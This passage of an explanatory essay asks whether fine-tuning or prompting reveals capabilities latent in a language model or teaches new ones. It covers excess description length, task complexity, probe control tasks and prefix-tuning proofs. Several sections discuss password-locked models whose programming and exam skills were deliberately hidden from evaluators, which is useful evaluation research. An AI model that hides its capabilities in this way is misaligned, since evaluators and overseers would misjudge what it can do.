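This rule gives the wrong result when training has hidden a capability so that no prompt can elicit it. A few training examples could restore French in the model that matched Ben, yet the rule treats that model like one that never learned any French.

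The rule also does not fully prevent the absurd conclusion, because prompts alone can make even a random network compute many different functions. A soft prompt is a sequence of lists of numbers that someone feeds directly into a model in place of words. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that soft prompts can make a very simple transformer with random weights approximate any function in a broad class, roughly those whose output does not change too abruptly as the input changes. Longer prompts give closer approximations.

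The proof shows how to build the prompt. Take n examples, each with an input xᵢ and the correct output yᵢ, and solve a set of linear equations to find one list of numbers for each example. When the network then receives a new input x, its output is close to

(w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

This is a weighted average of the outputs in the examples. The weight wᵢ falls as xᵢ gets farther from x, and h sets how quickly. The prompt contains the answers to the examples, and the network interpolates between them. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying would probably not exclude this, because the output changes with the input in the right way.

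The proof does not show that ordinary prompts can do the same, because people who type words cannot feed a model any numbers they like. But it does show that anyone who excludes weight changes must also restrict prompts. The line between prompts and weight changes is easy to apply but largely conventional. A rule against weight changes allows a soft prompt and forbids a low-rank adapter, though both can be small files of numbers fitted to a task.

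### Limiting the training

Another option is to count fine-tuning as elicitation only if it stays below some limit on data or computing power. Premise 3 then no longer supports the argument, because it assumes that the trainer can use as much data as the network needs. A limit of ten examples, for instance, correctly separates the programming model that Greenblatt and colleagues locked from an untrained network. The locked model often needed only one example, while an untrained network would learn almost nothing about programming from ten.

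But the same limit would wrongly class performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a new capability, because the locked model needed a few hundred examples to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden both capabilities on purpose, so a missing capability can't explain why one took more examples than the other. Raising the limit to 500 examples would fix this case, but it would also class more new, simple skills as ones the model already had.

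Limiting how many parameters the trainer may change works badly if the amount of data is unlimited. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze image-recognition networks at their random starting weights, except for two numbers per feature, one that multiplies the feature and one that is added to the result. In a 110-layer network, these numbers made up 0.48% of the parameters, or about 8,300 in all. Training only these gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, compared with 93.3% for training every parameter and 10% for guessing. An 866-layer network trained the same way reached 82%.

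Training half a per cent of the parameters was enough, but that doesn't show that the network could already recognise pictures. It also matters which parameters the trainer changes. When Frankle and colleagues trained the same number of parameters chosen at random, the best accuracy was only 56%. On the harder ImageNet test, the correct category was among the network's five best guesses 32% of the time when they trained the special parameters and 4% of the time when they trained random ones.

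Any particular limit is a convention, even one set in bits using Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, but people can have good reasons for choosing it. For example, an evaluator worried about small criminal groups could set the limit at what such a group can afford. But models would then gain capabilities whenever computing became cheaper, so the limit would measure what people can do with a model rather than what is in its weights.

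### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Testers could also revise premise 1 so that success after fine-tuning counts only if the fine-tuning data did not contain what the test asks for. This works best for arbitrary facts. In the Gene Ontology experiment, fine-tuning a model on some identifiers led it to produce others that were not in the fine-tuning data. Nobody can work out one arbitrary identifier from others, so the model had very probably learned the extra ones in pretraining.

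Testing a network on new questions is a poor way to tell whether fine-tuning revealed or taught a skill that follows a rule. Zhong and Andreas trained networks to add modulo 199, then tested them on pairs of numbers withheld from training. Networks with random middle layers still got all of these pairs right, because they had learned the rule from the other pairs. The subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues found were also tested on photographs that were not used in training. Correct answers to new questions show that a network has learned more than a list of answers, but it may have learned the rule during fine-tuning.

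A stricter tester could withhold the whole skill, for example by training a model only on history questions and then checking whether it can program. If it can, the skill almost certainly didn't come from that training. But this standard would also rule out much of the best evidence for hidden capabilities, including the recovery of the locked programming model, because the demonstrations that restored its skill were programs.

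The rule is principled because a test of what a model already knew should not supply the answer. But except for arbitrary facts, someone has to decide where one skill ends and another begins, for example, whether subtraction problems count as training for addition. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake found that models could learn sums without zeros and still fail when a zero appeared, so a model may learn one skill without another that seems to belong with it.

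### Comparing with an untrained network

A more promising revision of premise 1 compares the model with a network that has had no relevant pretraining. The tester gives both exactly the same fine-tuning and credits the model only with the difference. In the notation used earlier, where T(θ, D) is the system that results from training weights θ on dataset D, the model's advantage is

p(v | π, T(θ₀, D)) − p(v | π, T(θᵣ, D)),

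where θ₀ is the model's weights and θᵣ is random weights in the same architecture. An untrained network has no advantage over itself apart from chance variation between runs, so the conclusion that every network has every capability does not follow.

Researchers who study the internals of language models had to solve a closely related problem. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, either the activations already encoded parts of speech or the probe learned them from its own training. A version of premise 3 applies here. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the text.

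Hewitt and Liang's solution is to keep the same model but train the probe on a different task, which they call a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same list of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The model's activations cannot have encoded these labels in advance, so the probe has to memorise them. They subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity.

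They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer scored almost as high when it had to memorise random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence of what ELMo had encoded. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it also memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on random labels.

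Researchers still use control tasks on recent models, and they must design each one to rule out the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict which internal states, taken from a model's written reasoning, will lead to success when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

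The same idea would work for fine-tuning. A tester could train a model on questions with the right answers, and train a copy on the same questions with randomly assigned answers. If both learned equally fast, the first model's progress would be poor evidence that it already knew the right answers.

Random labels can mislead, however, when the model is good at learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt to make a language model label parts of speech. The model scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any method compared, although other tests in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. A pretrained model can find random labels easy to memorise because it already distinguishes words so well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive,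 since it does not show that the information was missing.

Comparing a model with an untrained network gives the right answer for the locked programming model, which would gain far more from a few correct programs than the untrained network would. But the comparison can fail in both directions. If a model could already add modulo 199, and the tester trained both it and an untrained network on thousands of such sums, both could reach 100% accuracy and the model would seem to have had no advantage. The tester can reduce this problem by comparing the two after only a few examples.

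The opposite mistake is harder to avoid. The models that Zeng, Griffiths and Lake first trained on English would have beaten the baseline at learning to calculate with zero, although none of them could do it beforehand.

Testers have a principled reason to subtract what fine-tuning would have given any network, but they still have to choose a network for the comparison. A random network is easy to make, but nearly any language model will beat it at nearly any task that involves language, because the random network has to learn the language as well as the task. Another good language model may have the same hidden capability, and then the difference will be close to zero. The most informative baseline would be a copy of the model pretrained on the same text with everything about the task removed. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake could control pretraining this closely because their models were small,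 but doing so for a frontier model would mean paying for its pretraining twice.

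## Can the amount a model learns from fine-tuning be measured?

Researchers can count the examples, parameters or hours of computing that a model needs before it can do a task. These counts give only a rough idea of how much the model learned, because an example that repeats what the model had already learned counts the same as one that adds something new. Donoway and colleagues try to measure the learning itself with excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of information that a model takes from its training data and that also help it with new examples. They expect EDL, relative to the improvement in performance, to be small when training reveals a capability and large when it confers one.

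### From surprise to bits

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. A computer can use these probabilities to compress the answers, giving short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones, much as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot. The ideal code for an answer with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, so an answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one sixteenth takes 4 bits. This length is the loss that supervised fine-tuning reduces.

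Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the model she would get by fine-tuning on them. Sending him the new weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the compressed answers instead:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the current model's probabilities and sends it.
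2. Bob decodes it using his copy, which gives the same probabilities.
3. Both of them train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for each remaining answer. The cost tends to fall as the model improves.

Alice and Bob can then go through the answers again as often as they like without sending anything more. The total Alice has sent is the prequential description length ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential").

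Some of this total does not reflect anything the model learned. For example, if a question has several good answers, even a fully trained model cannot be sure which one Alice has. Donoway and colleagues estimate this remaining cost by measuring the final model's average loss on new questions, L_test, and they subtract it once for each of the n training examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test,

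where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it.

Suppose the task is to pick which of sixteen French phrases translates an English one. Ben's model learned French in pretraining but can no longer use it. It starts by giving each phrase equal probability, so its loss on the first answer is 4 bits. Its loss is 1 bit on the second answer and 0.5 bits on each of the next eight, for a total of 9 bits. If its average loss on new questions after fine-tuning is also 0.5 bits, the EDL is 9 − 10 × 0.5 = 4 bits.

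Clara's model had no French in its earlier training data. It trains on 10,000 examples, and its loss averages 2 bits per example during training and also ends at 0.5 bits. Its EDL is 20,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 bits. The two models end up equally good at the task, but Clara's gained 3,750 times as much information from fine-tuning.

### Memorised answers do not count

On a graph of the loss on each answer, EDL is the area between the curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats a very similar area as the length of a description of the trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this idea by proving that such an excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the parameters the training algorithm tends to produce from the same inputs.

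Both papers subtract the bits the final model would need to encode the training answers, whereas Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits it would need for new ones. The difference matters when a model memorises its training answers. Suppose somebody trains a model on 1,000 questions and picks each answer at random from four options. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, or 2,000 bits in total. After many passes through the data, the model may have memorised all the answers and need almost no bits to encode them. Subtracting those few bits leaves nearly 2,000. But new random answers would still take at least 2 bits each, so the EDL is about zero. It can be negative if memorising makes the model confidently wrong about new questions.

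Donoway and colleagues checked EDL by shuffling the answers in real training data, and it fell to nearly zero, as it should. Hewitt and Liang's random labels were different because each word kept the same label every time it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels and apply them to new text.

### How much one answer can tell a model

To explain how a single example could reveal a capability, Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner that considers m rules equally likely and then sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits, or 3 bits for eight rules. They write that the example supplies this much information "regardless of the label's own entropy". The label is the example's answer, and its entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode it, which is at most 1 for a yes-or-no answer. On their account, a single yes or no could therefore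 supply many bits about the rule, and EDL would capture them.

Their own Proposition 5.2 conflicts with this. It limits one example's contribution to EDL to log₂ k bits, where k is the number of possible answers, so a yes-or-no answer can add at most 1 bit. The proposition's main case also assumes that exactly one rule fits the answer and that every possible answer fits the same number of rules. Both can be true only if there are as many possible answers as rules. Then log₂ k equals log₂ m, and the example supplies no more than the answer's entropy.

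The limit in the proposition also needs correcting, because it holds only on average. If seven of the eight rules predict "no" and one predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. A "yes" then provides 3 bits and identifies the correct rule, but if the learner's probabilities are accurate, this happens only one time in eight. The rest of the time the answer is "no", which provides about 0.2 bits and rules out one rule. The average is about 0.54 bits. A single surprising answer can therefore provide many bits, but a well-calibrated learner can expect at most 1 bit on average from each yes-or-no answer.

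The explanation of how one example can reveal a capability still works, because the model can reuse the same rule. Suppose only two rules are possible and they disagree about every question. One answer then takes 1 bit to encode and identifies the correct rule. The next thousand answers take no further bits, whereas each would have taken 1 bit without the first answer.

The number of bits in each example may also explain why the password-locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover on the MMLU exam but often only one to recover at programming. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, so it supplies 2 bits if the model is guessing evenly, and 300 answers supply about 600 bits. A program may run to several hundred tokens. If each token supplies only one or two bits, one program could supply as much information as all 300 exam answers.

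### Skills with many parts

Most skills require a model to learn more than one rule. Donoway and colleagues represent such a skill as K separate concepts, which come up equally often. The model predicts badly on a concept until it has seen one example of it, and well from then on. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on each question about it, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

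For example, suppose the questions are all yes-or-no questions on 100 topics. The model guesses on an unfamiliar topic, at a cost of 1 bit, and is always right on a familiar one:

| Training examples | Topics seen | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 83 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |

After ten examples, the model must still guess on about 90 of the 100 topics, so its loss on new questions is about 0.9 bits. Subtracting this loss leaves very little EDL. Further examples raise the EDL per example because they reduce the loss on new questions. The EDL per example peaks after about 1.79 × K examples and then falls, because most later examples are about topics the model has already learned.

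For Ben's model, by contrast, EDL per example falls as data is added. Its total EDL would still be 4 bits with 100 examples instead of ten, so the EDL per example would fall from 0.4 bits to 0.04. Donoway and colleagues therefore predict that EDL per example will fall steadily with more data when training reveals a capability, and that it may rise at first when training confers one.

But the rise in this toy model comes from the number of parts the skill has. A new skill with only one part would show no rise, even if the model had never been trained on anything like it. Using a code in which each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet might be such a skill. So a steady fall is good evidence that the model needed to learn little, but weaker evidence that it already had the capability.

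The format of the answers can mislead researchers too. If every training answer has the form "The answer is 42," the model soon learns this wording, whether or not it can do the sums. EDL per example may then drop, and a researcher could mistake this for a sign that training is revealing a capability when the model has hardly begun to learn the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend either counting only the loss on the number itself or teaching the model the wording beforehand.

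### Tests on language models

Donoway and colleagues report that both predicted patterns appeared on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance, and that reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information when the capability was new.

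The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what the model already knew. When Donoway and colleagues first taught a model to multiply in another notation, learning the target task took much less information. EDL per example also fell from the start, whereas without this preparation it had risen at first. Since the researchers changed only the model's earlier training, these differences are hard to attribute to the target task being easy. However, even the prepared model had never done the task in the target notation, so by a strict definition of capability, training conferred it in both cases.

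EDL also helps predict when a low-rank adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues divide a task's EDL by the number of parameters being trained. Adapters started to fall behind at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training revealed a capability, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it conferred one. An adapter with 128,000 parameters would therefore start to fall behind at about 1,300 to 13,000 bits in the first case and above 128,000 bits in the second.

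Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The limit for new capabilities is fairly close to this, so adapters learning them may run out of storage capacity. But the limit for latent capabilities is 20 to 200 times lower, which a lack of capacity can hardly explain. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical reason for the limits is still an open question.

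### Training a handful of parameters

A simpler way to restrict how much a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its parameters. In the experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 100 or fewer randomly chosen parameters could close as much as half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits (200 bytes), and 10,000 can hold at most 20 kilobytes.

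The share of the gap recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows. The same kind of curve fit the results across different subjects, question formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and it still fit when models used more computation to answer. These parameter counts are upper bounds on what a task needs, because the parameters were chosen at random and a better choice might require fewer.

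Being able to produce a capability by training only a few parameters does not prove that it was latent, since training half a per cent of the parameters in a random network was enough for it to recognise pictures fairly well. The number needed also depends on the data, because larger datasets take more parameters to fit. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training a random subset of parameters came close to full fine-tuning, but that full fine-tuning did comparatively better on larger datasets.

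*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method, in which training adjusts a short list of numbers and a fixed random rule spreads their effect over a much larger set of weights. A small image model needed a longer list to learn 100 picture categories than to learn ten, although the model's size was nearly the same for both. The only pretrained language model in the experiments had about 4.4 million parameters, and the paper warns against applying the results to large ones.

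### The shortest program that does the job

The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them to users. As evidence, some researchers have shown that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, and others that a few parameters or a good prompt are enough. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put these kinds of evidence on a single scale, the length of a computer program.

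They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The pretrained model's weights and the standard Python libraries don't count toward the program's length, but everything else does. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples to train the model on, or the weights of an adapter. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many complex tasks achievable with short programs.

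Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among long ones.

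The same methods, applied to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. In principle, a long enough program could contain an entire trained network, which would make the random weights irrelevant. On this measure, even a random network can show a capability, but only with an extremely long program.

The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining much easier to reach. But the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which they acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

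EDL measures what a model absorbed in one training run, whereas task complexity covers every way of getting the model to do the task. Nobody can compute task complexity exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore give only upper bounds, which could fall if somebody finds a shorter program.

A short program may also be very hard to find. The password for the locked programming model is 49 characters long, or 392 bits in ordinary text, so a tiny program would unlock it. This fits the intuition that the capability was there all along. But a tester who did not know the password would have practically no chance of guessing it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work or data needed to find it.

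Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their framework could help assess open-weight models by measuring how much access to the weights reduces the complexity of an unsafe task. If the reduction is small, releasing the weights does not make the task much easier. But to calculate the reduction, researchers would also need to know the length of the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, which they say is difficult to estimate.

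### The training method and the cutoff

EDL depends on how we train the model. Suppose we train Ben's model on the same ten examples but adjust its weights less after each one. Encoding the answers now takes 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, a total of 19. If further passes through the data bring the final loss to 0.5 bits per answer, as before, the EDL is 14 bits instead of 4, although the starting model, the examples and the final performance are the same.

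EDL depends on the training method as well as the model's weights. Donoway and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because some methods extract information from data more efficiently than others. They advise researchers to use the same method whenever they compare models or tasks. Even if an evaluator measures a high EDL for a dangerous task, someone with a better training method might need less information.

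The measure also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers for Alice to send. Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning and preference tuning will need further work.

Even in supervised training, a low EDL can't be interpreted without the change in performance, because EDL is low both when a model could already do the task openly and when it failed to learn anything. The result also depends on how many of the test questions involve what the model learned. If a model learns a rule that saves 2 bits on each question it applies to, but only 1% of the questions involve that rule, the average loss falls by 0.02 bits. An evaluator worried about one dangerous skill therefore has to measure it separately, not as part of a broad test.

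Finally, researchers who measure learning in bits still have to decide how many bits count as conferring a capability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a maximum program length or a minimum score, so they report the whole range of combinations. The choice of minimum score alone can greatly change the program length required. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of about 545 bytes, but reaching 78.4% took 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much.

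## Do examples in a prompt reveal a skill or teach it?

The examples in a few-shot prompt can give a model information it needs to succeed, even though they leave its weights unchanged. Success therefore doesn't by itself show that the examples revealed a skill the model already had. Suppose a prompt defines "dax" as seven and "blicket" as two, and the model correctly answers that a dax plus a blicket is nine. The model could already add because of its weights, but it got the meanings of the two words from the prompt.

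Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *task recognition*, the examples show the model which familiar task the user wants, and the model does it using what it learned in pretraining. In *task learning*, the model uses the examples to learn a link between questions and answers that it did not see in pretraining. Task recognition reveals a capability, while task learning is closer to conferring one, although the model loses it once the examples are removed from the prompt.

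### Choosing between familiar tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt doesn't include Curie's nationality or an instruction to give nationalities.

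Their explanation starts with pretraining. Biographies often give a person's name, nationality and occupation in that order, and a model that can tell from the opening lines what sort of document it has will predict the rest better. The same inference can identify what a list of examples has in common. In a simplified form, their formula is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt),

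where the sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. By Bayes' rule, p(task | prompt) is proportional to the task's probability before the prompt, multiplied by how probable the prompt would be if that were the task.

Suppose a model considers only two tasks when it sees a name. It gives a probability of 0.9 to stating the person's occupation and 0.1 to stating the nationality. If the task is nationality, the right nationality comes next with probability 0.8. If the task is occupation, this probability is 0.2, because some texts mention the nationality first. Each demonstration that states a nationality then multiplies the odds in favour of the nationality task by 0.8/0.2, or 4:

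| Demonstrations | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability that the right nationality comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The demonstrations have only changed which task the model treats as more probable, without making it better at either. If it had initially given the nationality task a probability of zero, no number of demonstrations could have raised that probability. Xie and colleagues assume that the task in the prompt is one the model met in pretraining, so their theory explains how examples can reveal a skill but can't show whether examples ever teach one.

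Choosing can also amount to learning if there are enough options. A model that can fit a straight line to any points in its prompt is, in a sense, choosing from infinitely many lines. Most people would say it already knew how to fit lines and learned this particular line from the prompt.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a formula of this kind on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled each prompt with as many examples as would fit and measured how the probability of the expected answer changed. They left out the last tenth of each prompt because many models got worse near their context limit. As a share of the average probability, the Bayesian formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three formulas that do not assume Bayesian reasoning. Arora and colleagues therefore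 say only that the models' behaviour is compatible with the Bayesian account.

They also trained small models on artificial documents containing only tasks the researchers knew. A little fine-tuning on one task strongly changed which task these models treated as likely, but not what they had learned about each task. If larger models are similar, a few examples in a prompt could bring back a skill that the model had stopped using because of fine-tuning.

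### Random answers and reversed answers

If examples only help a model recognise a task, their answers may not need to be right. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) supported this idea, reporting that replacing the answers in the examples with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still had to show the possible answers, the kind of text involved and the format. For instance, a film review with the wrong label still shows the model that it should label reviews as positive or negative.

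Pan and colleagues found that this was only part of what happens. In models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, task recognition alone gave fairly good results, but these did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models got larger and kept improving with more examples. The finding about random answers may therefore apply less well to today's much larger models.

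Unlike random answers, reversed answers contain a rule, so they can show whether a model learns one from the examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) uses examples that label hateful text as "non-hate" to test whether a model follows the reversed rule. A model that relied only on the labels' usual meanings would get these questions wrong. On tasks that require understanding a passage, all the models tested learned the reversed labels, including some without attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Models with attention gained the most from additional examples.

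This shows that models use the answers in a prompt, but learning a reversal takes only about 1 bit of information if the model is choosing between the usual labels and the reversed ones. The model still has to recognise hateful text, which it learned to do before it saw the prompt.

Recognition and learning also seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links them to different attention heads, and tests whether they are independent by disabling each group of heads while the model works with reversed labels. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition were worse at in-context learning.

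### Translating from a grammar book

The language Kalamang has only one published grammar book. In the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts that Tanzer and colleagues put parts of this book into the prompts of large commercial models, which then came close to human performance at translating Kalamang. If the models had learned almost no Kalamang in pretraining, the book must have supplied most of what they needed.

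*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) later examined which parts of the book helped. It compares translations made with the whole book, with only its example sentences and their translations, and with only the remaining text, which includes the grammatical explanations. In one case, the example sentences helped the model produce correct grammar more than the explanations did. In another, only the prompt with just the example sentences got "coconut leaves" mostly right, but it missed "one hundred", which the prompt with only the remaining text got right. These are individual cases, and all are translations into English because none of the researchers spoke Kalamang. According to Petrov's summary of the full results, the model made little effective use of the grammar and relied on the translated examples.

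The models therefore seem to have taken words and phrases from the prompt and combined them using a general ability to translate. By Greenblatt and colleagues' rule, this does not show that the models already had the capability to translate Kalamang, because the book supplies the ability, as a pasted dictionary would. The prompt taught the models something, but less than if they had learned the grammar from its description.

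### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) predicted in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that even many examples in a prompt would probably fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. The Kalamang results count against this prediction, unless the models had seen some Kalamang in pretraining. But Petrov and colleagues based their prediction on a proof about attention, and that proof still holds.

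The proof concerns *prefix-tuning*, which places trained lists of numbers before the input at every layer of a model and leaves the weights unchanged. A prefix can do anything an ordinary prompt placed before the input can do, so the limits on prefixes also apply to such prompts.

At each layer, a transformer updates a token with information from other tokens, in proportions that add up to 1. If token i gives a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention to token j, adding a prefix changes this share to

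Aᵢⱼ × (1 − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share that now goes to the prefix. Suppose the token "tomato" gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad" and 0.4 to "red". If a prefix takes half of the attention, these become 0.3 and 0.2, so "salad" still gets one and a half times as much as "red". Fine-tuning could reverse the order. Besides scaling down the layer's usual output, a one-token prefix can only add a fixed list of numbers to it, in proportion to the attention the prefix receives. This can indirectly change attention in later layers, but less freely than fine-tuning can.

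Petrov and colleagues showed the effect in a very small transformer that they had trained to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted digits into descending order with 85% accuracy. When the researchers trained a prefix instead, the model scored 0% on descending order because it still attended to the smallest digits first.

They trained another small model to sort numbers in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each number, or add two to each. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make it do any chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. This is a clear case of revealing, since the model could already do all four tasks.

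With a prefix, a larger model trained on the same tasks could also combine two of them. It sorted numbers and then added one to each with 93% accuracy, although it had never been trained on the combination. But the best prefix reached only 1% on a new task, replacing each number with how many times it appeared in the list. A low-rank adapter with as many parameters as the prefix reached 92% on this counting task in a smaller model, so the prefix's size alone doesn't explain its failure.

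Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. But *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes substantially changed the attention patterns of large language models and still performed badly, so the method may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skills.

The Bayesian account implies another limit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model that has learned to predict coins whose biases are spread evenly over the whole range. No prompt can make it predict optimally when the coin has one of two biases, for example 20% heads or 80% heads. Coin flips in the prompt can make the model more confident about a single bias, but they can't make it rule out every bias except those two. Soft prompts helped but didn't remove this limit, while changing the weights gave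 more flexibility.

### Prompts that contain the whole function

A few months later, the same three researchers proved what looks like the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy.

Petrov's thesis explains why the two proofs are consistent. The first shows that a prefix cannot change how the input tokens attend to one another, and the second does not rely on such a change. In the second, as in Hsu and Lai's proof about random transformers, the prompt supplies the function's values at many points and the network interpolates between them. The input only has to attend most to the nearest of these points. The attention head needs suitable weights for this, but the same weights work for every function.

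The particular function therefore comes entirely from the prefix. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related result, that one finite transformer could compute any computable function with the right prompt. A general-purpose computer can also run any program, but nobody would say it can do accounts before it has accounting software.

The required prefix may also be impossibly long. For inputs with eight dimensions, the fewest the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies the length that Petrov estimates is sufficient by about 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. A better proof might show that a shorter prefix is enough. Petrov also thinks that ordinary pretraining is highly unlikely to produce the weights he used to extend the result to functions of whole sequences. In practice, a random network is hard to prompt even for a simple task. *Probing via Prompting* reports that prefix-tuning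 a randomly initialised GPT-2 barely beat always giving the most common answer.

Prompts made of ordinary text are even more limited. Petrov and colleagues point out that a model with V tokens in its vocabulary has only V possible one-token prompts, but there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend such limits to longer text in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow no faster than a fixed power of the answers' length.

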